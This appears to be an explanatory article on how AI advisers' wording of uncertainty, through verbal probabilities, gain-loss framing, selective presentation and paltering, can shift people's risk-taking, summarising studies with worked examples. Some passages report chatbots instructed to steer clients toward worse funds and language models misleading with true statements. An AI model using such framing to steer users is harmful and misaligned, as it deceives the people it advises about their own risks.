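# How AI advisers can change the risks people take by the way they present uncertainty

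## What does it mean to shift someone's appetite for risk without saying anything false?

An AI adviser is a chatbot or assistant, usually built on a large language model, that people consult before making a decision. Many of these decisions, such as whether to buy a share or have an operation, are risky in the ordinary sense that nobody knows how they will turn out. A useful answer has to describe that uncertainty, and there is nearly always more than one true way to do it.

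A sample chart from an experiment in *Communicating Asset Risk* (Siebenmorgen, Weber and Weber, 2000) shows a share that gained value in eight of ten years and lost value in the other two. An adviser could write that the share "rose in eight of the past ten years" or that it "fell in two of the past ten years". A client who knows that no year was flat can work out either sentence from the other. But the same client might buy after reading the first and hold back after reading the second.

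Can the way an adviser presents facts make people take more or less risk than they otherwise would, even if every statement is true? Here, a presentation is a particular wording, format and ordering of a fixed set of facts. Risk appetite is how much risk a person accepts in actual choices, such as the share of their savings they put into stocks. An outsider can observe this appetite, but quite different causes can produce the same observed appetite.

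### What a gamble is worth to someone

Suppose you get £200 if a fair coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The expected value, the average over many tosses, is ½ × £0 + ½ × £200 = £100. Many people would rather have a sure £100, or even a good deal less, than toss the coin.

Economists usually model this with a utility function, which assigns a number to each amount of money according to how much the person values it. Suppose the function is the square root, and count only the money at stake. The expected utility of the coin toss is then ½ × √0 + ½ × √200, or about 7.07. A sure £50 has the same utility, because √50 is also about 7.07. That £50 is the person's certainty equivalent, the sure amount they value exactly as much as the gamble. They would therefore take a sure £60 over the toss, but would choose the toss over a sure £40.

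The £50 gap between the expected value and the certainty equivalent comes entirely from risk attitude, meaning how a person values a gamble whose odds are known and understood. In expected utility theory, risk attitude is the curvature of the utility function. *A Domain-specific Risk-attitude Scale* (Weber, Blais and Betz, 2002) gives the usual measure as −u″(x)/u′(x), which for the square root is 1/(2x). A positive value means aversion to risk. A person with a straight-line utility function scores zero and would value the toss at the full £100. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes expected utility as the prevailing theory of how one ought to choose, but lists risk aversion among four major challenges to it. The square root is therefore a convenient model, and real people may not fit any such curve.

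Perceived risk, by contrast, is how likely and how bad a person believes the unwanted outcome to be. People have little room to disagree about this with a fair coin but plenty with a share, because the client has to form a belief about the share from whatever description they get.

Many people also dislike ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the odds themselves. They would rather bet on a bag of 50 red and 50 black balls than on a bag of 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix, a pattern that Daniel Ellsberg made famous in 1961. An adviser who dwells on how little anyone knows about the odds might therefore put a client off a risk without changing the client's best guess of those odds.

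### Three ways to change the same choice

Weber and her co-authors write a person's preference for a risky option as a simple sum:

preference = a × (expected benefit) + b × (perceived risk) + c

Weber and colleagues call the coefficient b, which is negative for someone who dislikes risk, perceived-risk attitude. Two people can turn down the same investment because one sees a lot of risk in it, or because the other sees little but minds it more. Weber and colleagues cite research finding that entrepreneurs differed from other managers in being too optimistic about the risks, but had no greater taste for risk itself. The distinction matters if you want to change what someone does, or to find out how an adviser changed it, though they argue that it is immaterial if you only want to predict what someone will do next.

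The first channel is the client's beliefs about the odds. For the person with square-root utility, a gamble that pays £200 with probability p and otherwise nothing has a certainty equivalent of £200 × p². If an adviser whose best estimate is 75% writes that success is "likely", a client who takes the word to mean 75% values the gamble at £112.50, while one who takes it to mean 65% values it at £84.50. The second valuation is £28 lower, even though both clients have the same attitude to risk and the adviser said nothing false.

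The second channel is attitude to risk. A client might correctly understand the 75% but have a more sharply curved utility function, the cube root. Their certainty equivalent would be 200 × 0.75³, or about £84.38. An observer who saw only what each client would pay could barely tell this client from the one who heard 65%, and would need to ask them what odds they believe in.

Researchers disagree about how far presentation can change people's attitude to risk while their beliefs stay the same. Prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses differently, allows for such changes. Weber and colleagues are more skeptical, because in the studies they review, perceived-risk attitude stays fairly constant across groups and situations once differences in perceived risk are accounted for. But their "perceived risk" covers more than beliefs about odds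 and outcomes. In one study they cite, most people judged a sure loss to be riskier than a gamble over losses, though nobody was mistaken about the odds. Under the narrower definition of perceived risk used above, part of what they attribute to perception would count as attitude.

The experiment behind the share example shows that changing people's beliefs about risk can have a much smaller effect on their choices. Siebenmorgen and his co-authors asked business students in Germany and the United States to imagine inheriting 50,000 marks or $30,000 and to invest it in up to five of sixteen assets. Some students saw each asset's past returns as a bar for every year. Others saw the same history as a smooth curve showing how often returns of each size would occur. The students then forecast volatility, meaning how widely future returns would spread. German students who saw only the bars made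 a median forecast about 29% below the historical figure, while those who saw only the curve came in about 9% above it. The curve also raised the American students' forecasts. Siebenmorgen and his co-authors suggest this is probably because a curve makes extreme outcomes stand out.

The format had a clear effect on ratings of how risky the assets were only in the German data. Students who saw the curve tended to buy safer assets, but the difference was not statistically significant. The riskiness ratings predicted which assets students bought, but the volatility forecasts did not. A changed forecast alone is therefore weak evidence of a changed risk appetite.

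The third channel is how much the client relies on the adviser. Suppose the client's own guess is a 50% chance of success and the adviser states 75%. A client who gives the adviser's figure a weight of one fifth ends up believing the chance is 55% and, with square-root utility, values the gamble at £60.50. With a weight of four fifths, the same statement leads to a belief of 70% and a value of £98. A client may also simply do what the adviser recommends without considering the odds.

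An experiment by Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, comes close to isolating reliance. Participants chose between two index funds, one of which left the investor with more money whatever the market did, so risk attitude could not affect which fund was better. When the researchers instructed a chatbot to promote the worse fund, the share of people who picked the better one was 29.3 percentage points lower than among people who got no advice. Presenting the chatbot as the service of a bank with a stake in the choice did not weaken its influence. But the chatbot was arguing for a product, so the result is only weak evidence of what wording alone can do.

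### Equivalent presentations, selective presentations and lies

Two presentations are equivalent if a reader can logically derive the same facts from both. "Rose in eight of ten" and "fell in two of ten" are equivalent. So are two charts of the same prices with differently scaled axes, at least for a reader who checks the numbers. But *Scale matters* (Huber and Huber, 2019) found that a narrower scale on the vertical axis made an asset seem significantly riskier at the same volatility.

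An ideal reasoner who attended only to the facts would make the same choice under two equivalent descriptions of them. Decision theorists call this requirement description invariance, and for decades psychologists treated violations of it as errors. In *Framing Effects and Rationality*, Sher and McKenzie argue that violations are not always errors, because a listener also learns from the speaker's choice of wording. If speakers tend to choose one wording when some further condition holds, that wording is evidence of the condition.

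A perfectly rational listener can respond differently to two logically equivalent sentences. Suppose human advisers say a share "rose in eight of ten" 80% of the time when it has done better than others like it, and 40% of the time when it hasn't. Otherwise they say it "fell in two of ten". A listener starts with even odds on whether the share has done better. After "rose", the probability is 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.4), about 67%. After "fell", it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.6), or 25%.

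In the standard example, people rate ground beef more highly when the label reads "75% lean" than when it reads "25% fat". Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain one interpretation, which is that shoppers reasonably take "75% lean" as a hint that beef is typically less lean than this. Sher and McKenzie think the evidence for such hints is strong when the description concerns a single proportion, but less clear for choices between a sure thing and a gamble.

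With an AI adviser, the inference depends on whether the system's wording tracks the facts as a human's does. If the company running the system has instructed it always to use "rose", the word carries no information about how the share compares with others, and the listener's probability should stay at 50%. Someone who interprets the sentence as they would a human adviser's makes a mistake by following a habit that usually works well.

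In selective presentation, by contrast, the adviser chooses true statements that leave out or play down relevant facts. If the adviser says only "Its best year returned 52.8%", which is true, a careful listener can notice the gap and ask, but can't deduce the 17.7% loss. Strictly speaking, writing "likely" when the estimate is 75% is also selective, since the reader can't recover the number from the word. The bars and the curve are a borderline case, because a reader could draw the curve from the bars but couldn't tell from the curve which year was which.

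When someone uses true statements to create a false impression, psychologists call it paltering. *Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a recruiter who has found only one suitable candidate. While negotiating with her, the recruiter remarks that more than 100 people applied and that the ten strongest got interviews. Both statements are true, but they suggest she has rivals when she doesn't. Staying silent when the candidate assumes she has rivals would be a lie by omission, and claiming to have three other people ready for an offer would be an ordinary lie. In the paper's experiments, negotiators who paltered did about as well as those who lied, and targets who discovered the deception judged the two similarly. They judged paltering even more harshly when it came in reply to a direct question.

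An adviser can also mislead a client with a true statement, which is called paltering. Suppose a client asks, "Could I lose a lot in one year?" and the adviser replies, "It rose in eight of the past ten years." The reply doesn't address how large a loss could be, but it would pass a fact-check, unlike the false claim that "it has never lost more than 10% in a year". *JANUS* (2026), an evaluation of how language models mislead with facts when pursuing a goal, draws on research on paltering, framing, argument order and numerical precision.

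None of this provides a neutral presentation against which to measure a shift. Siebenmorgen and colleagues point out that no gold standard exists for the correct level of perceived risk, so choosing a format always involves a value judgment. Any claim that an adviser raised someone's risk appetite compares the adviser's presentation with some other way of giving the facts. That comparison doesn't show whether the change was for the worse.

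### Steering and accident

Steering means presenting information in a way meant to move people's decisions in a direction set by the adviser or its operator (the company that deploys the system). For instance, a broker that earns a fee on every trade might instruct its chatbot to lead with gains. The promotional chatbots in the index fund experiment were steering in this sense, although they went well beyond presentation.

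Advisers can also influence clients without meaning to. Human advisers may give distorted advice sincerely. Greubel and colleagues cite research on financial advisers who put their own money into the same costly products they recommend. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026), language models chose between a safe and a risky asset after viewing images unrelated to the payoffs. Positive images raised the rate of risky choices by 16.8 percentage points, while the models' stated probabilities hardly changed. If a model's recommendations can shift in the same way, a client may receive bolder advice that nobody intended.

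Simply having access to a chatbot may also affect how much risk people take. *The Double-Edged Mind* reports an experiment with 374 participants in which those who could consult a chatbot were more likely to enter the stock market and to stay invested. This doesn't show that the chatbot's wording was responsible, and owning some stocks may well have been good for them. A client reading a single answer usually can't tell whether a bias is deliberate or accidental, but the two need different remedies. A rule against instructing a chatbot to favour gains won't correct a bias that its developer never noticed.

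### How many people ask

Many people already bring such decisions to AI. Opinium's *AI and Investing* found that 54% of 836 UK retail investors surveyed in June 2026 had used AI for information related to investing. The figure was 78% among those aged 18 to 34 and 22% among those aged 55 and over. Not all of this is advice, as 14% had used AI to explain financial terms, while 11% had used it to get ideas about what to invest in. Professional Paraplanner's *One in four retail investors turn to AI to support financial decisions* (2026) reports that a Fidelity International study, which asked a narrower question, found that 23% of UK retail investors used AI to help inform investment decisions.

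Investors' trust in AI bears on the reliance channel. Opinium found that 45% of investors trusted AI chatbots for investment guidance and 49% did not. Among those who had used AI to learn about investing, about 72% trusted it as a source. Using AI may have increased their trust, or people who already trusted it may have been more likely to use it, and a single survey can't distinguish these explanations.

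KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, found that 29% of American adults used AI tools at least monthly for health information and advice, up from 17% two years earlier. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reports that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users asks about healthcare each week.

Human advisers have verbal habits too, but these vary from person to person. One doctor says "likely" where another says "three in four", and across a country some of those differences cancel out. But if a widely used model tends to write "likely" for a 75% chance, and readers on average take that to mean 65%, the habit pushes many decisions in the same direction, even if the effect on any one of them is too small for the person to notice.

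## Does a word such as "likely" lead to different choices than a number?

A verbal probability is a word or phrase for a likelihood, such as "likely" or "a slight chance". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, officially defines "likely" as a chance of at least 66% and "virtually certain" as at least 99%. David Budescu and colleagues found that readers of IPCC reports often interpret these phrases as different probabilities. Printing a numerical range beside the phrase brings readers closer to the intended meaning. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues also tested this remedy on 924 people.

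Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 people in the UK what number they attached to five of the IPCC's phrases:

| Phrase | IPCC meaning | Median answer | Mean answer | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 5% | 10.3% | 0% and 95% |
| unlikely | 0–33% | 25% | 26.5% | 0% and 80% |
| about as likely as not | 33–66% | 50% | 47.3% | 2% and 100% |
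| likely | 66–100% | 70% | 69.5% | 25% and 100% |
| virtually certain | 99–100% | 95% | 91.7% | 20% and 100% |

Some of the most extreme answers are probably mistakes, since it's hard to believe anyone thinks "exceptionally unlikely" means 95%, but ordinary disagreement is large too. The standard deviation for "likely" was 11.4 points, so readers one standard deviation below and above the average take the word to mean about 58% and 81%. To someone with square-root utility, a gamble that is "likely" to pay £200 is worth about £67 if the word means 58% and £131 if it means 81%.

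High and low readings of a phrase partly cancel out across many people, unless the average reading differs from what the adviser meant. It does differ at both ends of the scale, where a phrase meant as 99% was read as 92% on average and one meant as 1% was read as 10%. Part of the gap at the top arises because nobody can answer above 100%, so stray answers pull the average down. The medians, which stray answers hardly affect, are closer to the official meanings but still don't match them.

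The number people attach to a phrase also depends on what the phrase describes. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) cites experiments in which people read the same phrase as a higher likelihood when the event was common and, with base rates held constant, when its consequences were severe. Teigen (2025), a psychologist who has studied such phrases since the 1980s, describes another example in the lecture *EADM Lifetime Contribution Award, SPUDM 2025*. People saw a chart of what a highway might cost, and 79% agreed that a cost of 100 to 110 million dollars was "likely", although the chart gave that band a 16% chance. The band was in the middle of the range of possible costs, and people seem to call an outcome likely when it is typical.

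"Can" is even less precise. When Teigen and colleagues showed people how long a sample of batteries had lasted and asked them to complete "the battery can last … hours", people tended to choose values from the top of the range. An adviser who writes that a fund "can return 30% in a year" may be telling the truth even if the fund hardly ever returns that much.

### Words that point towards or away from an outcome

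Teigen described to a class a lottery with 1,000 tickets, ten prizes of $100 and one of $1,000. When he asked the students to complete "it is possible to win …", 80% wrote $1,000. He then gave them "it is almost impossible to win …", and they wrote $1,000 again. Both sentences are true of the same one-in-a-thousand chance, but only the first would encourage people to buy a ticket.

Words for probability differ in what Teigen calls directionality. "Possible", "likely" and "a chance" draw attention to the outcome happening, while "uncertain", "doubtful" and "unlikely" draw attention to it not happening. Researchers test a phrase's direction by asking people to finish a sentence. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because …" people give reasons for a rise, and after "It is not quite certain that …" they give reasons against one. People agree far more about a phrase's direction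 than about what probability it stands for.

A phrase can suggest a higher probability than another phrase while drawing more attention to the chance that the event won't happen. Teigen described two forecasters, one who said it was "possible" that oil would reach $20 and one who said it was "not quite certain". Two thirds of people thought the second forecaster had the higher probability in mind. Another group was told that oil did reach $20, and two thirds of them said the first forecaster had been more right.

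In 1999 Teigen and Brun tested whether decisions depend on whether a phrase points toward success or failure. Their participants read about Marianne, a migraine patient considering a new and controversial treatment. Nearly all of those told there was "some possibility" it would help said they would advise her to try it, compared with a third of those told it was "quite uncertain" that it would help. People take both phrases to mean a chance of roughly 30 to 35%. Among participants who saw only a number, 58% recommended the treatment.

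The participants had nothing at stake, and the two phrases match only roughly. But a difference of a few points in the perceived odds could hardly account for a gap that large. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) reports experiments in which verbal probabilities conveyed an implicit recommendation more clearly than a probability, while numbers did the opposite. Marianne's advisers may have taken the phrases as recommendations for or against trying, which would help explain the gap.

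Sher and McKenzie argue that a speaker's wording is itself evidence. If so, people who choose differently because of the wording aren't necessarily being foolish. Juanchich and colleagues found in 2010 that people tend to describe a chance that has risen from 30% to 60% as "probable", and one that has fallen from 90% to 60% as "not certain". So a listener who takes "not certain" as a hint of bad news is often right.

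A negative phrase can discourage or encourage risk, depending on whether it describes a gain or a loss. "It is quite uncertain that the treatment will help" is a reason to refuse it, but "side effects are unlikely" is a reason to accept. Teigen reports recent work by Juanchich and colleagues in which people tended to disregard climate outcomes described as "unlikely" but kept paying attention when the same outcomes were called a "low probability". An adviser who wants a client to take a risk could therefore use positive phrases for the gains and negative ones for the losses, without misstating the odds.

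### Selling a lottery ticket

Bodenberger and Thommes tested whether words change choices when money is at stake, and whether any change comes from misreading the words. They recruited 200 people for an online experiment with five rounds. In each round, participants drew a ticket that would pay either 200 pence or nothing. The researchers randomly assigned 149 people to read the chance of winning as one of the five IPCC phrases and 51 to read it as a number (1%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 99%). Each participant then named the lowest price they would accept for the ticket.

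The selling procedure rewards people for stating the price they really think the ticket is worth. A computer makes a random offer between 0 and 200 pence. If the offer is above your price, you sell the ticket and receive the offer. Otherwise, you keep the ticket. Suppose the ticket is worth 120 pence to you. If you asked for 150, you would miss an offer of 140, and if you asked for 90, you could have to sell for 100. You do best by naming 120, which is your certainty equivalent. One randomly chosen round counted for real money.

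| Chance of winning | Expected value | Average price (number) | Average price (phrase) | Effect of words after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2p | 74.8p | 75.8p | −3.4p |
| 25% | 50p | 97.8p | 89.3p | −10.4p |
| 50% | 100p | 120.5p | 109.0p | −13.9p |
| 75% | 150p | 153.8p | 140.3p | −23.5p |
| 99% | 198p | 173.4p | 163.2p | −6.4p |

In the matched comparison, the differences at 50% and 75% are statistically significant at the usual 5% level and the other three are not.

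Misreading could explain part of the raw gap. People took "likely" to mean 69.5% on average, 5.5 points below the 75% shown to the other group. In the group that saw numbers, the average price rose by 33 pence between 50% and 75%, or about 1.3 pence per point. At that rate, reading the chance as 5.5 points lower should reduce the price by about 7 pence, roughly half of the 13-pence gap.

To remove this part, Bodenberger and Thommes used coarsened exact matching. They sorted participants into bins by age, gender and the number each person attached to the phrase (or, for the group shown a number, that number). They kept only the bins that held people from both groups, and weighted the people in them so that the two groups had the same mix. For "likely", 61 of the 149 readers remained, all of whom took the word to mean between 75% and 80%. Among these people the gap grew to 23.5 pence, although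 it should have vanished if misreading were its only cause.

Matching has drawbacks, though. Participants were randomly assigned to see words, but not to read "likely" as 75%. Those who did may differ from other readers in ways that age and gender don't capture, although the analysis also adjusted for numeracy and response time. Participants also gave their numbers after setting their prices, so the prices may have influenced the numbers. The match was also loose at the bottom of the scale, where the readers who remained took "exceptionally unlikely" to mean 4.9% on average, compared with 1% in the other group.

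The estimates are also imprecise. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0 to 28 pence at the 50% level and from about 3 to 44 pence at the 75% level. Neither result would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. The experiment is decent evidence that words can make people value a good bet less, even when they read the words as intended, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

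Bodenberger and Thommes explain the result by ambiguity aversion, a dislike of unknown probabilities. In their account, a person who guesses that "likely" means 75% still can't be sure, and so values the ticket less. But arithmetic could produce the same pattern. At 75%, prices in the numbers group clustered around 150 pence, the ticket's expected value, while prices in the words group were more spread out, with some clustering at 100. People who see "75%" and "200 pence" can multiply them to get a price, which they can't do with "likely". If so, the effect might be smaller for a decision about an operation, where there is nothing to calculate.

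The prices at the lowest probabilities are another reason not to rely on the exact figures. Participants asked for about 75 pence for a ticket with a 1% chance of winning and an expected value of 2 pence. Those with high numeracy scores asked for much less, which suggests that many of the others found the task difficult.

### Is the effect general?

The lottery ticket data don't establish that words make people cautious about medium and high chances but not about low ones. All five matched estimates are negative, and the one for "unlikely" (−10.4 pence) is not far from the one for "about as likely as not" (−13.9 pence). The estimate for "unlikely" is not statistically significant, mainly because it is less precise. To show that the effect depends on the likelihood, an experiment would need many more people and a direct comparison of the gaps at different likelihoods.

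Milczarski, Borkowska and Białek (2025), in *No evidence of risk aversion or foreign language effects*, found no general caution about chances described in words. They offered 281 participants, mostly Polish students, a choice between a sure 15 złoty and a lottery whose chance of winning was described only in words. They set each prize so that the lottery was worth 15 złoty on average, using the numbers an earlier group had given for the phrases. That group read "uncertain" as 24.5%, for example, so the prize was 15 / 0.245, or about 61 złoty. People who don't mind risk should take about half of such lotteries, and people who dislike it should take fewer. The participants took about 47%, which was not significantly different from half.

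The average covers large differences between phrases. Among those who read the phrases in Polish, 81% took the lottery when winning was "certain", but only 33% when it was "likely" and 27% when it was "probable". Without "certain", the average falls to 42%. The low figures for "likely" and "probable" fit the British prices quite well. But when winning was "uncertain" and the prize was 61 złoty, 54% took the lottery despite the low chance and the discouraging word. Milczarski and colleagues had no group that saw numbers, so their results can't show whether words made anyone more or less cautious than numbers would have. They recommend a direct comparison as the next step.

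Both experiments concerned winning money. Bodenberger and Thommes cite work by Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2018) suggesting that people may dislike ambiguity only when they stand to gain and the likelihood is moderate or high. If so, an adviser who describes the likelihood of a loss in words instead of numbers might not make a client more cautious. A word such as "unlikely", which draws attention to the chance that the loss won't happen, could even make the client less cautious. The evidence supports only the claim that people pay less for a fairly probable gain when its likelihood is described in words.

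### Why advisers like words and clients like numbers

In 1990 Erev and Cohen described how people prefer to give probabilities in words but receive them in numbers, which researchers now call the communication mode preference paradox. Numbers help receivers because they are more precise and can be used directly in a decision. But senders often have no exact figure to give. A manager who feels that a project will probably finish on time may have no basis for saying "75%", and giving that number would wrongly imply that the manager had calculated it.

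Words also protect forecasters. If a forecaster says that a share will "possibly" rise and it falls, nobody can point to a wrong number. Bodenberger and Thommes cite research in which this vagueness helped forecasters keep their credibility after errors.

Collins and Mandel found that the protection depends on the forecast. When forecasters had given an event a low probability and it happened, those who had used numbers kept more credibility than those who had used words. When it didn't happen, those who had used words were seen as more credible. For high-probability forecasts, the format made no difference. Directionality is a plausible explanation. "Unlikely" points to the event not happening, so the forecaster looks wrong if it does, whereas "a 25% chance" leaves open the possibility that it will. Choosing "unlikely" to protect one's credibility may therefore be a mistake.

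A company that deploys an AI adviser has some of the same motives for being vague, because a vague phrase is harder to quote in a complaint. It has less excuse for vagueness when its software has already calculated a probability.

### The numbers language models attach to words

Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to assign a number from 0 to 100 to each of eleven probability phrases. They compared the answers with averages that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. The models ranked the phrases in the same order as people and gave very similar numbers for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". For the phrases in between, the models tended to give higher numbers. The largest gap was for "possible", at about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The models' numbers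 for "unlikely" and "likely" were, on average, about five points higher than people's.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a phrase to describe it, and then asked in a separate query what number the phrase meant. GPT-5.5's answers were off by 4.5 points on average, and Claude Opus 4.5's by 6.6. Some small models did much worse. Llama3-8B was off by 27.7 points, more than the 25 it would have been off by if it had always answered 50. A company that runs its adviser on a small, cheap model may get phrases that even the same model can't reliably turn back into the original numbers.

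The gap between models and people may partly reflect the age of the human data. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that the studies behind their human averages long predate these models and that usage may have changed since. More recent samples suggest it might have. In the British experiment, people's average readings of "unlikely" and "likely" also add up to 96. The Polish participants in the first experiment by Milczarski and colleagues put "possible" at 59% in English and 54% in Polish, closer to the models' 51 than to the older human figure. These samples are small and the tasks differed, but the results are a reason to doubt that current models and readers are far apart.

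A model can also use a phrase in the normal sense and still be wrong about the odds. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied the phrases that GPT-4o, an older model, attached to its answers to science questions. They gave each phrase the probability that best predicted which answers were correct. The value for "very likely" was 36%, whereas people read the phrase as 85%. The fit is crude, since it put plain "likely" at zero. It also measures the model's reliability rather than the sense in which it uses the phrase.

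If models do use words such as "likely" for higher probabilities than readers infer, the effect on risk-taking depends on whether the word describes a harm or a benefit. A patient told that side effects are "unlikely" would underestimate the danger and be more willing to take the drug. If the model instead described an operation as "likely" to succeed, the patient would underestimate the chance of success and be less willing to have the operation.

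## Do people choose differently when the same odds are put as gains, losses, percentages or counts?

An adviser who gives exact numbers instead of words such as "likely" still has to choose how to present them. If 85 of every 100 patients survive a treatment, the adviser can report the 85 who survive or the 15 who die, and can give either figure as a percentage or a count. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) showed how much the choice between reporting survivors and deaths can matter, using short questionnaires that students at Stanford and the University of British Columbia filled in during class.

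Students imagined a disease that would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and chose between two programs. One group of 152 read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the sure option. Another group of 155 read about the same programs in terms of deaths. With the sure option, 400 people would die, while the gamble had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the sure option.

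The problem gives the odds explicitly, so the students were unlikely to form different beliefs about them. The wording therefore seems to have changed their attitude to risk.

### Prospect theory's explanation

In expected utility theory, people value final outcomes, and 200 survivors are 200 survivors however anyone describes them. In prospect theory, people value gains and losses measured from a reference point, and a description can move that point. Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, gives the value function with the typical parameters that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992:

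v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25 × (−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent is below one, each further life saved adds slightly less value than the one before, and each further death adds slightly less harm. The table applies this to the disease problem. It omits the factor of −2.25 because that multiplies both loss options equally and can't affect the choice between them.

| Wording | Sure option | Gamble | Gamble divided by sure option |
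|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved | 200^0.88 ≈ 105.9 | ⅓ × 600^0.88 ≈ 92.8 | 0.88 |
| Lives lost | 400^0.88 ≈ 194.9 | ⅔ × 600^0.88 ≈ 185.6 | 0.95 |

When the outcomes are described as lives saved, the gamble has only 88% of the value of the sure option, so we would expect people to choose the sure option. When they are described as deaths, the gamble is only 95% as bad as the sure option, so we would expect people to gamble. Loss aversion, the tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as gains, plays no part in this reversal, although popular accounts often name it as the cause.

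With these parameters, the gamble is as good as saving 172 people for sure under the first wording. Under the second, it is as bad as 378 certain deaths, which would leave 222 survivors. Switching from the first wording to the second therefore raises the gamble's certainty equivalent by 50 lives, though the odds are the same.

Prospect theory also replaces probabilities with decision weights, which strengthens the pattern because the weights are typically lower than the probabilities when these are moderate or high. For instance, if someone treats the two-thirds chance of 600 deaths as though it were 60%, the gamble seems 86% as bad as the sure option, rather than 95%.

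The theory predicts that an adviser could encourage risk by choosing the reference point. Tversky and Kahneman describe a person at the race track who has lost $140 and is considering a $10 bet on a long shot. The person can see the bet as a chance to win $140 at the risk of losing $10, or as a chance to end the day even at the risk of ending it $150 down. The second view should make the bet more tempting, and long shots are most popular in the last race of the day. A chatbot would set the same reference point if it truthfully told an investor that a risky share "could get you back to break-even".

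Dividing a gamble into stages can also change people's choices. Tversky and Kahneman offered 81 people a 25% chance of $30 or a 20% chance of $45, and 42% chose the $30. They offered another 85 people a two-stage game with a 75% chance of ending at the first stage with nothing. Players who reached the second stage would receive either a sure $30 or an 80% chance of $45, but had to choose before the game began. Since 25% of 80% is 20%, the overall odds were the same as before, yet 74% now chose the $30. One participant in ten played for real money. The $30 was certain only for players who reached the second stage, and most would not. An adviser creates the same impression of certainty by describing a payout as "guaranteed if the fund meets its target", even if the client can work out the overall odds from what follows.

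### How large the effect is, and when it disappears

The original 50-point difference was unusually large. Kühberger reports a 1999 meta-analysis of more than 40 studies modeled on the disease problem, in which people chose the sure option 63% of the time when it was described as a gain and 41% when it was described as a loss, a difference of 22 points. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied the problem's subject, numbers, odds and layout and found an average difference of about 26 points. The effect persisted across nearly all these variations, including when the odds were given as a fraction, a percentage or words.

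Estimates based on Cohen's d, which measures a difference in standard deviations, cover a wider range:

| Evidence | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis, about 30,000 participants and a broad mix of tasks | 0.31 |
| Steiger and Kühberger's extended reanalysis, 2018 | 0.52 |
| Many Labs replication project, 2014 | 0.60 |
| Survey of over 100,000 people in 49 countries, 2022 | 0.61 (a closely related measure) |

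The 2018 reanalysis corrected for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print only significant results. Such a correction normally lowers an estimate, so it's odd that this one came out higher. The Many Labs figure is more convincing because the project pooled the results of every participating laboratory, whether or not they were significant. An effect of 0.60 is like raising the share of people who make a given choice from 36% to 64%, according to Kühberger's conversion.

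The framing effect depends heavily on the sure option being incomplete. "200 people will be saved" doesn't mention the other 400, while the gamble states both its good and bad outcomes. When researchers completed the sentence, so that 200 people would be saved and 400 would not, the effect disappeared. It also disappeared when they instead left out the gamble's two-thirds chance that nobody would be saved. The two original wordings are still equivalent, since anyone can subtract 200 from 600, but many people evidently either don't do the subtraction or give the result little thought.

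Kühberger and Gradl found in 2013 that when people rated each option separately, the wording changed their ratings of the sure option but had little effect on their ratings of the gamble. An adviser may therefore change a client's willingness to take a risk by rewording only the sure option. Suppose a client is deciding whether to move savings from cash into shares. The adviser could say that cash will keep 97% of its buying power over the next year or that it will lose 3%, and describe the shares in the same words either way.

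Choosing between treatments for a hypothetical disease is very different from risking one's own money. Experimenters can't easily make people lose their own savings, so they give participants money to lose. In the gain version, a participant might choose between winning $2 for sure and a one-third chance of winning $6. In the loss version, the participant receives $6 and chooses between losing $4 for sure and a two-thirds chance of losing it all. In 2002, Kühberger and colleagues tested real and imaginary payoffs and found the usual pattern only with larger amounts. With small amounts, people gambled under either wording.

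People also respond more consistently when they see both versions. *When and why framing effects are neither errors nor mistakes* (McKenzie, Sher and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants read the gain and loss versions of a slightly changed disease problem one after the other. In the gain version, 71% chose the sure option, compared with 55% in the loss version. These figures include only the 53% of participants who passed a fairly difficult comprehension check, so the 16-point gap may not hold for people who read less carefully.

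Making people deliberate has reduced the framing effect in some studies, but education offers little protection. Tversky and Kahneman found the effect among university faculty and physicians, and Kühberger finds no consistent link with thinking style and only a slight one with numeracy. The influence of low probabilities is more disputed. A later version of prospect theory predicts that when probabilities are low, people will gamble on gains and play safe on losses, the opposite of the usual pattern. McKenzie and colleagues cite evidence that low probabilities do change the effect, but the 1999 meta-analysis found no such reversal. An adviser describing rare side effects therefore can't assume that results from one-in-three gambles apply.

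Mentioning losses does not always have a large effect. Health messages can describe what people gain by acting, such as by having a screening test, or what they lose by not acting. In the meta-analyses that Kühberger reviews, the two versions differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.10 standard deviations. Wording that describes a single option, such as "lean" or "fat", has clearer effects on what people think of it, but not necessarily on what they plan to do. In a meta-analysis of 25 food studies, positive wording improved attitudes by 0.82 standard deviations and intentions by only 0.05.

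### Percentages, counts and denominators

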